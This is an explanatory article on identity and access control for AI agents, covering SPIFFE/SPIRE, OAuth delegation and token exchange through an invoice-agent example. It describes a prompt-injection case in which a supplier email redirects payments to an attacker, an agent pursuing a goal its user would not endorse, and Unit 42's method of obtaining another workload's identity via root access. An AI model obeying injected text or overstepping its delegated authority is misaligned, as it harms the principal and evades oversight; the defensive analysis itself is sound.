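# Non-human identities for AI agents: authentication, least-privilege access and the limits of identity tools for monitoring intent

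## What is a non-human identity, and what changes when the software is an AI agent?

A non-human identity is an identity that software, rather than a person, holds in a computer system. An employee who opens the company's payroll program logs in under her own name. When the program automatically sends the monthly salary file to the bank overnight, the bank still has to know who is sending it, so the program has its own account. Companies have used such accounts for decades. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, counts service accounts, API keys, automation bots and workload identities as non-human identities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

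An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system that produces text in response to text) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox search or a payment form. Like other software, an agent that reads mail and pays bills needs an identity and credentials to log in to the mail server and payment system. Its actions after it logs in are harder to predict than those of other software.

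### The vocabulary of access control

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether that requester may do what it asks. A bank authenticates a payroll program by checking its credential, and authorizes it by confirming that it may submit salary payments. The principal is the person, organisation or program in whose name a request is made.

A service account is an account that an administrator creates for a program. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to another program's interface (its API), much as a person types a password. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that anyone who holds an API key can call the service, so the key does not prove the caller's identity. The post adds that a key usually gives access to the whole service.

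Many systems instead use tokens, which are pieces of data that a login service issues to a program and the program presents to other services. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use. It works like a cloakroom ticket, which lets whoever holds it collect the coat.

A key pair removes that weakness. It consists of a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. The holder signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the private key. A service that requires proof of possession accepts a token only if the caller also signs the request with the right private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

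The most common format for signed tokens is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura describe in *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (2015) as a compact way to transfer claims between two parties. A claim is a short statement in a fixed form. One token might name its issuer (the company's login service), its subject (the payroll program), its audience (the bank) and its expiry time (ten minutes from now). The issuer's signature lets the recipient check where the token came from and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the program presenting the token is the one that received it from the issuer. A signed JWT can therefore still be a bearer token.

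### An invoice agent and its four identities

Suppose a small company runs an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. It works for Ana in the accounts department. It reads the supplier mailbox, looks up purchase orders and queues payments of up to 5,000 euros. Ana starts it in the morning and does not watch each step.

The agent runs in a loop. A surrounding program sends the language model its instructions (match each invoice to a purchase order, queue the payment if they agree, otherwise leave a note for Ana) and a list of the available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and its inputs. The program makes the call, using whatever credential the company gave it, and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn. For a bill of 1,840 euros from a paper supplier, the loop might run three times: read the message, fetch the purchase order, queue the payment. Each step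 sends a request to a different system, which has to authenticate and authorize it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes the same general pattern, in which an agent takes instructions, uses them to gather further context, processes the results and may then act.

Saying that the payment system should record "the agent's identity" is too vague. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things the phrase can mean. For the invoice agent, they are as follows.

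| What "identity" refers to | In the invoice agent | What can carry it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses the next step | A model card, or a hash of the model's weights | Retraining, or a switch to another model |
| Configured agent | The instructions, plus access to the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment queue | A published description of the agent, or a hash of its instructions | An edit to the instructions or the list of tools |
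| Running workload | The process that started on one server at eight this morning | A short-lived certificate or signed token | Every restart |
| Delegated authority | Permission to queue payments of up to 5,000 euros for Ana | A token that names both Ana and the agent | Expiry or withdrawal of the permission |

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. A model card is a developer's document describing a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the card is only a disclosure, with no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs identities, belongs in the workload row.

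Each of the four can change without the others changing. If the company moves to a newer model overnight, the process can receive the same kind of certificate and Ana's permission still stands, but the agent may treat a doubtful invoice differently the next day. If the server restarts, only the workload is new. If Ana leaves the company, the authority she delegated should end that day, though the model, the instructions and the process could all continue. Otsuka and colleagues warn that treating the four as one leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. For instance, a company might replace the agent's certificate every hour but let anyone on staff edit its instructions.

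They locate most identity-related vulnerabilities at the level of the configured agent. An attacker can steal its credentials, misuse its tools or subvert its instructions without touching the underlying model. They treat delegated authority separately because a model, a configured agent or a workload can each carry it.

### What differs from older software

An invoice program from fifteen years ago also had an account and ran unattended, but its programmer had written every step in advance. It found the order number, compared the totals and queued the payment if they matched. An administrator could read the code, list the systems it would contact and grant access only to those. With the agent, the model chooses each next step as it works. If a purchase order is missing, one run might leave a note for Ana, another might search the mailbox for an older copy, and a third might match the invoice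 to a similar order.

Otsuka and colleagues tie this to nondeterminism, meaning that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and they conclude that a credential which verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. That is true, but it also applies to employees with valid badges and to conventional programs, which have bugs. The difference with agents is that an administrator can know less beforehand about what they will do. Randomness is not the main reason, since even a model that always gave the same answer to the same text would meet messages that nobody had anticipated. Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them) when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST adds that agents may try several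 paths to a goal and, given broad access, may use tools or data that nobody expected them to use.

Agents are also easy to copy. Anyone with the files can run the same model with the same instructions many times over, and if every copy presents the same API key, no service can tell one from another. Ordinary web servers also run as many identical copies, which rarely causes problems because the copies behave alike. Copies of an agent can come to behave differently as each reads different material. Suppose the company starts ten copies of the invoice agent at the end of the month and one of them pays a bill twice. If they share a key, the payment log records one name for all ten and doesn't show which copy made the mistake or what it had been reading. Many agents also run only briefly, for a single task, and by default keep no memory between tasks, so little about them persists for a long-term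 identity, like an employee's, to refer to.

The last difference is that the text an agent reads can change what it does. A conventional program treats the text of an invoice as data, so a sentence in it has no effect on the program's steps unless the programmer has made a mistake. A language model receives both its instructions and the supplier's message as text. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow someone other than its principal. For example, a message in the supplier mailbox might contain an ordinary invoice followed by a line telling the reader to send this and all later payments to a new bank account. If the agent complies, its credentials do not change.

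### Three senses of "intent"

Writing on agent identity often turns to "intent" at this point, and the word covers three separate things.

The user's intent is what the principal wants. Ana wants genuine suppliers to receive the right amount, once, by the due date, but she has written down only some of this. She did not think to tell the agent to be suspicious of a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, though she would say so immediately if asked.

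The declared purpose is the stated reason for the access. It might be an entry in the company's records, such as "accounts payable: match invoices and queue payments", or a phrase attached to a single request.

An agent's operative goal is what its behaviour is actually aimed at. The term implies nothing about whether the agent has inner experience. If the agent keeps finding ways to empty the mailbox, even by paying bills that Ana would have queried, then an empty mailbox is its operative goal, whatever its instructions were.

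The declared purpose, what Ana wants and the agent's operative goal can all agree, or they can differ in any combination. If Ana writes "clear the backlog before Friday", the agent may serve the declared purpose and still miss what she meant. After a successful prompt injection, the operative goal is to pay an attacker, while Ana's wishes and the purpose in the company's records are unchanged. If the company had recorded the purpose as "finance automation", almost any payment would match it, including one that Ana would never have approved.

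Otsuka and colleagues use "intent" in all three senses. They write of a "registered principal's intent", of behaviour that diverges from "declared intent", and of the intent behind an agent's next tool call. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and the answer depends on the sense. An agent can convey a declared purpose in a message field, but it can convey its operative goal only if its account of itself is accurate, which is in doubt after an injection. The evidence for each sense also differs. Ana can be the authority on what she wanted, and a record can settle what the company declared, but an observer has to infer an operative goal from the agent's behaviour or from the workings of the model.

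### How organisations credential agents today

Non-human identities already outnumber people by a wide margin, though estimates vary. Otsuka and colleagues cite a ratio of 144 to 1, which comes from Entro, a company that sells security products for such identities. Entro analysed more than 27 million non-human identities among its own customers in the first half of 2025, according to Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. A year earlier the ratio was 92 to 1, according to SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*.

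Other vendors report different ratios. O'Reilly cites estimates of about 45 to 1 from Rubrik and 82 to 1 from CyberArk's 2025 study. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*, based on a survey of 2,930 security leaders, gives 109 to 1. The threefold spread suggests that the companies differ in whom they ask and what they count. All of them count far more than AI agents. A forgotten API key from 2016 adds as much to the ratio as the invoice agent does, so none of these figures measures how many agents there are.

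The figures usually cited for how companies identify their agents are that 21.9% of organisations treat them as independent principals and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues report both figures, which come from a 2026 report by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing APIs and agents. Gravitee (2026) describes its research as a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. The two percentages may not belong to a single breakdown. Otsuka and colleagues present the organisations using shared keys as part of the remainder outside the 21.9%. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a weaker, secondary account of the same report, links the 45.6% specifically to how agents authenticate to one another. It is safer to treat the percentages as answers to two different survey questions.

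The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives a less stark picture. It reports that 52% of organisations use workload identities for agents, 43% rely on shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under human user identities. These shares total more than 100%, so many organisations evidently use more than one approach. The 52% need not contradict Gravitee's 21.9%, because a company can give the running process an identity and still have no record of the agent as a separate principal. The survey collected 228 responses in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questionnaire. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity vendor Strata, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames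 and passwords.

Nearly every figure here comes from a company that sells a remedy, so none should be taken as exact. The surveys do agree that shared and borrowed credentials are common, and the reason is convenience. NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial agent working, and that people commonly give agents their own personal or company credentials. These practices make it harder to reconstruct what happened later. In the Aembit-funded survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. If Ana lends the invoice agent her password, for example, the payment log will show her name beside every transfer the agent makes, even those she never saw.

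## How does SPIFFE prove which program is calling?

Suppose the invoice agent needs a password for the payment system. The company could write the password into the program's files, but anyone who copied the files would have it. It could instead keep the password in a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them to authorized programs. The program would then need a credential to open the vault, and the company would have to keep that credential somewhere. Needing a first secret to fetch the others is what Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the "Secret Zero" problem.

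SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a program an identity without requiring it to hold any secret beforehand. It calls the holder of such an identity a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a process or container. A workload that has just started has nothing to authenticate with, so SPIFFE forbids the local service that issues identities from requiring its callers to authenticate. The service should instead identify the caller through an outside source, such as the kernel (the core of the operating system), which can report which process opened a connection. The workload must not have to take any active part in this check.

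### Names and identity documents

An administrator first chooses a trust domain, a name for the set of systems that rely on one signing authority. The company picks `example.com`. Each workload then gets a SPIFFE ID, a structured name that begins with the trust domain. The invoice agent's is `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent`. Everything after the domain is the path, and SPIFFE leaves its meaning to the administrator. The path could instead be a random string, with a separate register of what each string stands for.

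No registry assigns trust domain names, so two organisations can choose the same one. Neither could impersonate the other, because each signs with its own keys, but the two could not connect their systems. SPIFFE therefore suggests building the name from a web domain that the organisation already owns.

A SPIFFE ID proves nothing by itself, since anyone can type it. A workload presents it inside an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which also contains a signature from the trust domain's authority and, in most forms, a public key. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares the SVID to a passport, which must be hard to forge and visibly belong to the person presenting it. The signature protects against forgery, and the public key lets the holder prove possession of the matching private key.

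### How the invoice agent gets its SVID

SPIRE is the reference software for issuing SVIDs. It consists of a server, which holds the signing keys and the list of identities, and a helper program on every machine. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents, so "node agent" is a clearer name (a node is a physical or virtual machine).

Suppose the company rents virtual machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and runs the invoice agent on them in Kubernetes, software that runs containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across a group of machines. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* and *Registering workloads* describe the procedure, which for the invoice agent goes as follows.

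1. An administrator writes a registration entry on the server. The entry contains the SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors (properties that a process must have to receive that ID) and a parent ID, which identifies the node agents that may hand it out. The selectors here require the Kubernetes namespace `finance`, a named partition of the system, and the Kubernetes service account `invoice-agent`.
2. A node agent starts on one of the machines and goes through node attestation, in which it proves to the server which machine it is running on. It obtains an identity document that AWS supplies to the machine and passes it to the server, which asks AWS whether the document is genuine. The server can also collect further facts, such as the tags that the company has put on the machine.
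3. The server issues the node agent an SVID of its own and sends it the registration entries that its machine may use. The node agent creates a key pair for each entry, has the server sign a certificate for each, and stores the results.
4. At eight in the morning the invoice agent's process starts and connects to the Workload API, the local interface through which workloads obtain SVIDs. On Unix systems this is normally a socket that only programs on the same machine can reach.
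5. The node agent carries out workload attestation. It asks the kernel for the number of the calling process, and uses that number to look up the process's Unix user, its Kubernetes service account and the container it runs in.
6. The node agent compares these properties with its stored entries. If the process has every property that an entry lists, the node agent hands over the certificate, the private key and a trust bundle, the set of public keys and certificates for checking other programs' SVIDs. If no entry matches, it refuses.

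Other environments need different proofs in the second step. A machine may prove its identity with a private key held in a security chip, or the node agent may present a token issued by Kubernetes. Where no platform can confirm the machine's identity, an administrator can copy over a join token, which works once and expires after ten minutes by default. The join token is itself a first secret, so a bare machine still needs one, though it is short-lived.

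The node agent also has to verify that it has reached the real server. It does this using a copy of the server's public certificate, which an administrator installs in advance. The copy need not be secret, but nobody must be able to replace it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that skips this check for testing, and warns that an attacker positioned between the node agent and the server could then control the whole SPIRE installation.

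The choice of selectors decides which programs can obtain the invoice agent's name. Four common selectors differ considerably in what they let through.

| Selector | Where the node agent gets the answer | What still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Unix user ID | The kernel | Any process under that user on a permitted machine |
| Kubernetes namespace and service account | The local Kubernetes component | Anything the company starts under that account, including a new version of the program |
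| Container image digest | The local Kubernetes component | Every running copy of one exact package, whatever settings it loads afterwards |
| Pod UID | The local Kubernetes component | One pod, until Kubernetes replaces it |

An image digest is a hash of the packaged program, and a pod is a group of containers, usually one or a few, that Kubernetes starts together. When an entry combines selectors, a process must satisfy all of them. Requiring a specific digest stops someone who can start containers under the right account from running their own program under the invoice agent's name, but the administrator must then update the entry at every release.

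### Certificates, tokens and rotation

SVIDs come in several formats. An X.509-SVID is a certificate in the format websites use, and it contains the SPIFFE ID. A JWT-SVID is a signed token whose subject is the SPIFFE ID and whose audience is the service the workload intends to call. It contains none of the workload's keys, so it is a bearer token.

SPIFFE advises using X.509-SVIDs wherever possible. JWT-SVIDs are for cases where certificates won't work, such as when a proxy or load balancer sits between two programs and each program has a secure connection only to the proxy. A service that receives a JWT-SVID could pass it on and appear to be the original caller, although the audience field limits where that would work.

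SPIFFE's newer *WIT-SVID* format combines the two ideas. The token includes the workload's public key, and a service must reject the token unless the caller also proves that it holds the matching private key. A WIT-SVID accompanies a single request, whereas an X.509-SVID normally authenticates a whole connection. The format is still at the "incubating" stage, and support for it in programming languages is likely to be limited at first.

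By default, an X.509-SVID from SPIRE lasts one hour and a JWT-SVID five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The node agent replaces a certificate once half its lifetime has passed, so the invoice agent receives a new one about every thirty minutes. The process keeps a connection to the Workload API open, and new certificates arrive over it without a restart or any action by Ana. An attacker who copies the certificate and key fifteen minutes after issue can use them for another 45 minutes, whereas a stolen API key works until somebody notices and cancels it.

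If an administrator deletes a program's registration entry at 9:00, a one-hour certificate issued at 8:45 stays valid until 9:45, unless the company also distributes a revocation list. Under SPIFFE, client programs should stop using an SVID that the Workload API has withdrawn, but a program that an attacker controls can keep using it until it expires.

The facts in an SVID stay in force until it expires, so SPIFFE advises against including anything likely to change before then, such as a service owner's name, a role or an access policy. Ana's limit of 5,000 euros is also likely to change, so it belongs in a credential that carries delegated authority, as an OAuth token can.

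### Two programs authenticate each other

The payment service also has an SVID, for `spiffe://example.com/finance/payments`. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites, only the website normally presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do.

When the invoice agent queues the 1,840-euro payment, its surrounding program connects to the payment service, which sends its certificate. The program checks that an authority in its trust bundle signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the SPIFFE ID is the one it expected. The payment service makes the same checks on the invoice agent's certificate. Each side also proves that it holds its private key by signing part of the exchange. The surrounding program does its part without the language model. It holds the agent's key, which never has to appear in the text the model reads, where an injected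 instruction could make the model reveal it.

A service needs to compare the caller's SPIFFE ID with the one it expects, as well as check the certificate's signature. A valid certificate from `example.com` shows only that the caller is one of the company's workloads. A payment service that checked only the signature would accept the company's public web server as readily as the invoice agent.

After all the checks, the payment service still has to decide whether the invoice agent may queue this payment. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes SPIFFE as handling only authentication, to which an organisation must add policy software or separate credentials that carry permissions.

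### Federation between trust domains

Suppose the company's bank also uses SPIFFE, with the trust domain `bank.example`. Neither organisation's trust bundle contains the other's signing keys, so each rejects the other's certificates. Under federation, the two domains exchange trust bundles so that their workloads can authenticate each other.

Each organisation publishes its bundle at an address that the other's server reads periodically. An administrator also marks the invoice agent's registration entry as federating with the bank, so the Workload API delivers the bank's bundle along with the company's own. When a trust domain retires a signing key, it publishes a new bundle without that key.

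SPIFFE requires a program to check each SVID only against the bundle of the trust domain named in it. If the payment service pooled all the keys it knew, the bank's authority could sign a certificate for `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent` and the payment service would accept it. If no bundle matches, the program does not trust the caller.

Federation lets the bank confirm a name from another domain, but the bank must still decide how much to trust that name. According to SPIFFE, a role called "admin" in one domain does not make its holder an administrator in another. A foreign domain might also include in its SVIDs a claim that it has authenticated a particular customer. An attacker who has taken over that domain can make this claim about any customer.

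Administrators have to set all of this up beforehand. Segat argues that this manual configuration makes established forms of federation a poor fit for AI agents, because an agent with an open-ended goal cannot always anticipate which outside services it will need. Segat would extend SPIRE with token exchange, attestation of individual workloads across domains, and a distributed ledger in which organisations record their trust roots. How much an agent needs these additions depends on the services it uses. The invoice agent deals with one bank and a handful of internal systems, which are easy to configure by hand. An agent that books travel from any supplier it finds online is closer to the case Segat has in mind.

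### What a valid SVID proves

When the payment service completes a mutual TLS connection with the invoice agent, it has cryptographic proof that the caller holds the private key matching the certificate, and that the authority for `example.com` signed that certificate for that SPIFFE ID with an expiry time that has not passed.

Accepting that the process calling the payment service is the one the company registered also requires trusting that SPIRE worked as intended. In the issuance procedure, the server signs the certificate before the invoice agent's process has started. The signature therefore shows that a node agent on an approved machine was entitled to hold that identity, but it does not reflect any observation of the process. Only the node agent examines the process, and the payment service has no access to that examination.

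The proof therefore depends on the server, the machine and the platform. An attacker with the server's signing key could issue an identity under any name in the trust domain. Someone who can write registration entries could add one that gives the invoice agent's SPIFFE ID, with a genuine certificate, to a program of their choosing. SPIRE can keep an audit log on the server, but the setting is off by default. The machine matters because the kernel and the node agent run on it, and the platform matters because AWS and Kubernetes supply the facts that SPIRE compares with its entries.

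Even when every component is sound, an SVID covers only the workload, one of the four identities that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish. If the program loads its instructions from a database and sends its text to an outside provider's model, the instructions and the model can both change while the same selectors still match. Proofs about the hardware or the model need other techniques.

### Compromised nodes and loose selectors

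Unit 42 tested what happens to SPIRE when an attacker gains root access (full administrative control) on a Kubernetes node. When an ordinary process on the node requested a neighbouring workload's identity, the node agent refused. The researchers then used root access to make the agent identify their process as that workload, and it issued them a valid SVID in the workload's name. A service receiving that SVID could not have distinguished their process from the real workload. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

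The node agent learns about processes from the operating system, which an attacker with root controls. The trick doesn't exploit a flaw in the cryptography, and patching it would not remove the agent's dependence on the operating system. Unit 42 advises organisations to assume that root access to a node gives access to every identity scoped to that node.

The number of identities an attacker can obtain by taking over one machine depends on the parent ID in each registration entry. An example configuration from Istio, an open-source system for managing traffic between services, gives all the node agents in a cluster (a group of machines under one Kubernetes installation) a single shared SPIFFE ID and registers a workload under it. Every machine in such a cluster is entitled to every identity registered that way, so an attacker who took over any one of them could obtain them all. The company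 could instead register the invoice agent under a few machines set aside for finance. An attacker who took over a web server then couldn't use the invoice agent's identity to access the payment system. But Kubernetes could no longer place the invoice agent on whichever machine had room.

A loose selector weakens the proof even without an attack. One sample command in *Registering workloads* uses the SPIFFE ID of a particular service account but selects only on the namespace. If the company did the same for the invoice agent, a reporting script that a colleague started in the `finance` namespace could call the Workload API and receive an SVID for `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent`. There would be no error or alert, and the payment log would record the script's actions under the invoice agent's name.

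AI agents add a version of this problem inside the container. Many agents have a tool that runs code the model has written. If that code runs in the invoice agent's own container, it has the agent's service account and image digest. The Workload API requires no secret from it, so it can obtain the agent's SVID. Every call to the Workload API must include a fixed header, which guards against attackers who induce a program to send a web request on their behalf, since such a request would usually lack the header. Code that can compose its own requests can add the header itself. A company that gives an agent a code tool should therefore run the code in a separate container with no access to the Workload API socket.

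### Ten copies, one name

A registration entry maps a program's properties to a name, so programs with the same properties get the same name. The ten month-end copies of the invoice agent, one of which paid a bill twice, would all reach the payment service under a single SPIFFE ID. Copies on the same machine may even share a certificate and key, since the node agent creates one key pair per entry. SPIFFE gives the company shorter-lived credentials and better protection against theft than a shared API key, but the log is no better at showing which copy made the mistake.

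SPIFFE allows a separate name for each pod. The administrator could register each pod with its UID as a selector and a SPIFFE ID such as `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent/7`. According to Istio's documentation, a companion program called the SPIRE Controller Manager can register each new pod automatically. Selecting a pod by its UID doesn't make the log more specific if the SPIFFE ID stays the same. Istio's older example does this, checking the process more strictly but still giving it the service account's SPIFFE ID.

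When each copy of a program gets its own identity, the delay in receiving it may matter more than the load of issuing extra certificates. By default, the SPIRE server reloads its entries every five seconds and node agents fetch updates every five seconds, so a new copy could wait around ten seconds for its identity. That is trivial for a process that runs all day but awkward for an AI agent that runs for twenty seconds to handle one invoice. The signing load is small by comparison. If 10,000 copies ran at once on one machine, renewing their certificates every thirty minutes would take about six signatures a second, while SPIRE's default limit is 500 a second from each network address.

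The payment service also has to recognise the new names. A rule that lists one exact SPIFFE ID would reject all ten copies, so the company would need a rule that accepts any path beginning `finance/invoice-agent/`, and would have to make sure that no other program receives such a path. The company must also record what each copy was doing, or nobody will be able to trace "copy 7" in the log after Kubernetes has deleted the pod.

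Token identifiers are a simpler but partial solution. A WIT-SVID may include a unique identifier, and a service that logs it can match the entry to the issuer's record of that token. The SPIFFE ID stays the same, so the payment service's rules don't need to change. But SPIFFE allows a node agent to give the same token and identifier to two copies on one machine, and its guidance to implementers is to consider how this affects auditing. The identifier reliably distinguishes copies only if the company prevents this reuse.

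Giving each session its own name is harder, because one process may handle many sessions. The invoice agent's program might work through forty invoices in turn, clearing the model's text between them, all within a single process. The simplest solution is to start a separate pod for every session, which lets SPIRE distinguish the sessions but adds a start-up delay each time. Otherwise, a trusted program must identify each session to SPIRE. SPIRE's Delegated Identity API lets an approved program, called a delegate, describe a workload and collect the matching SVID. The *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* states that the delegate can impersonate any workload whose SVID it can obtain, so a fault in the delegate would make the session identities unreliable.

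For the invoice agent, giving each copy its own pod and path seems reasonable. The ten extra entries add almost no overhead, and the company could tell from the log which copy paid the bill twice. A separate name for each invoice would make sense only if the company expected to investigate individual invoices often enough to justify the added complexity.

### Cloud identities and production use

The large cloud providers address the first-secret problem in a similar way. A provider starts the customer's virtual machine, so it knows which machine is asking and can issue it a credential directly. SPIRE builds on this by accepting AWS identity documents, Azure managed identities or Google's instance tokens as proof of a machine's identity. A company that runs everything with one provider may not need SPIRE.

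Connections that cross the provider's boundary use workload identity federation. According to Segat, Google Cloud introduced the term in 2021 and other providers adopted the practice. A program outside the cloud presents a credential from its own issuer to the provider's token service, which checks it and returns a token for the cloud's resources. The company then doesn't need to store a long-lived account key. An administrator must register each outside issuer with the token service.

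A cloud identity spares the company from running a signing authority, as it would with SPIFFE, but the provider defines the names and decides where they work. With SPIFFE, the company defines its own names and can use them across several clouds and its own machines. The two approaches have similar weaknesses. Copies of an agent that run under one cloud service account share its name, and the provider knows about the machine but not what the agent has been reading.

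The two approaches also work together. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, documents how customers who run SPIRE can authenticate to its service with a JWT-SVID. A helper program publishes the trust domain's public keys in the format used by OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Once the customer registers the helper's address as an issuer, Anthropic's service can validate a JWT-SVID like any other OpenID Connect token. An invoice agent built on Claude could then call the model without a stored API key.

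SPIFFE is a graduated project, the highest maturity level, of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that also hosts Kubernetes. Unit 42 describes SPIFFE and SPIRE as widely deployed in Kubernetes and cloud environments but gives no count. The 52% of organisations that told the Cloud Security Alliance they use workload identities for agents may be using SPIFFE, a cloud provider's identities or something else.

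## How does an agent get authority to act for a person or another agent?

When the invoice agent queues the 1,840-euro payment, its SVID identifies it to the payment service. The service must also check that Ana has allowed the agent to queue payments, and up to what amount. If the agent logged in with Ana's password, it could do everything she can, and she could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to give a program limited access without handing over a password.

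### The four roles in OAuth

The resource owner is whoever can grant the access, here Ana. The client is the program that requests it, here the invoice agent. The resource server holds what the client is requesting, such as the payment queue. The authorization server, here the company's login service, checks who Ana is, records what she allows and issues access tokens that the resource server accepts.

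*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for agents, recommends OAuth's authorization code grant when a person delegates to an agent. For the invoice agent, the grant works as follows.

1. The agent's program sends Ana's browser to the login service with a list of the access it wants.
2. Ana signs in there, preferably with something phishing-resistant such as a passkey, and approves the list.
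3. The login service sends the browser back to the program with an authorization code, a short-lived string.
4. The program sends the code straight to the login service, proves that it is the registered client, and receives an access token.

The program never handles Ana's password. For work that no particular person requested, such as a nightly mailbox cleanup, it can request a token in its own name without involving Ana.

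Scopes are short strings that name kinds of access. The payment service might define `payments.queue` and `payments.approve`, and the login service writes the ones Ana has approved into the token. The token also names its audience, so a payment service that checks the audience will refuse a token meant for the mail server, even though the same login service signs tokens for both.

When an agent requests one token for several services, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) treats the request as asking for every scope at every service. If the invoice agent asked for `read` and `write` at the mailbox, the purchase orders and the payment queue, it would be asking for six rights, but it only needs to read mail, read orders and write to the queue. Three separate tokens, one for each service, would give it exactly those rights.

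A scope is only a name, so it is also a poor place for Ana's 5,000-euro limit. The company can enforce the limit inside the payment service, or use Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that allows a token to include structured fields specifying the permitted operation.

### Acting as Ana or acting for Ana

Suppose Ana signs in to the company's accounts portal and starts the agent, and the portal passes the agent her access token. If the payment service accepts that token, it treats the agent's requests as Ana's. Jones calls this impersonation, because within the rights the token covers, no recipient can distinguish the agent from Ana. The login service can limit impersonation by issuing a token in Ana's name that covers one scope, lasts a few minutes or works only once. The payment log will still attribute the agent's actions to Ana, just as if she had lent the agent her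 password.

Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the credential names both it and Ana. An ordinary OAuth token can do this in a simple form, with Ana in the subject claim and the agent in the `client_id` claim. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use both claims when they decide on a request. This simple form is enough when the agent itself asked Ana for approval. It does not cover an agent that receives a token issued to another program, such as the portal, and it cannot name a second agent that the first one delegates to.

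### Exchanging Ana's token for a narrower one

Token exchange fills both gaps. It lets a program hand one token to an authorization server and get back another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the standard as RFC 8693 in January 2020.

The invoice agent's program sends the login service a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the agent itself. The subject token is the one the portal passed on, and the actor token can be the agent's JWT-SVID. The request also names the audience and the scope. The login service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a claim called `may_act`, which names a party entitled to do so; otherwise the company's own policy decides. The login service then issues and signs a token with claims such as these:

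```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments.queue",
  "iat": 1790841600,
  "exp": 1790841900
}
```

The token has an issuer (`iss`), a subject (`sub`) and an `act` (actor) claim that gives the agent's SPIFFE ID. The last two claims are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They differ by 300, so the token expires five minutes after it is issued.

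The new token needs a short life because the exchange does not link it to the original. If an administrator cancels Ana's original token at 8:02, the new one normally keeps working until it expires at 8:05. If the login service had issued the new token for a full working day, the agent could keep queueing payments all afternoon for someone who had left the company at noon.

A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation. Even when the agent supplies one, Jones lets the authorization server decide whether to name both parties, so a company that wants both names in its payment log has to request them and check that they appear. The company should also configure the server to require every program to authenticate before exchanging a token, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

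### A second agent

Now a supplier in Boston sends a bill in dollars. The invoice agent passes the conversion to a currency-conversion agent, which has to reserve an exchange rate with the company's treasury service. The invoice agent first obtains a token whose audience is the currency agent. The currency agent presents that token to the login service as its subject token, with its own SVID as the actor token, and receives one for the treasury service:

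```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/currency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent"
    }
  },
  "aud": "https://treasury.example.com",
  "scope": "rates.reserve",
  "iat": 1790841660,
  "exp": 1790841960
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each one nested inside it names an earlier actor. The treasury service could read the whole path from Ana to the currency agent, but RFC 8693 permits it to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the request. The RFC describes the earlier actors as "informational only".

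So under the standard, the treasury service cannot enforce a rule such as "no reservations that began with the invoice agent". If the company wants that rule, the login service has to apply it when the currency agent asks for its token. The nested names still help an investigator afterwards if every exchange preserved them.

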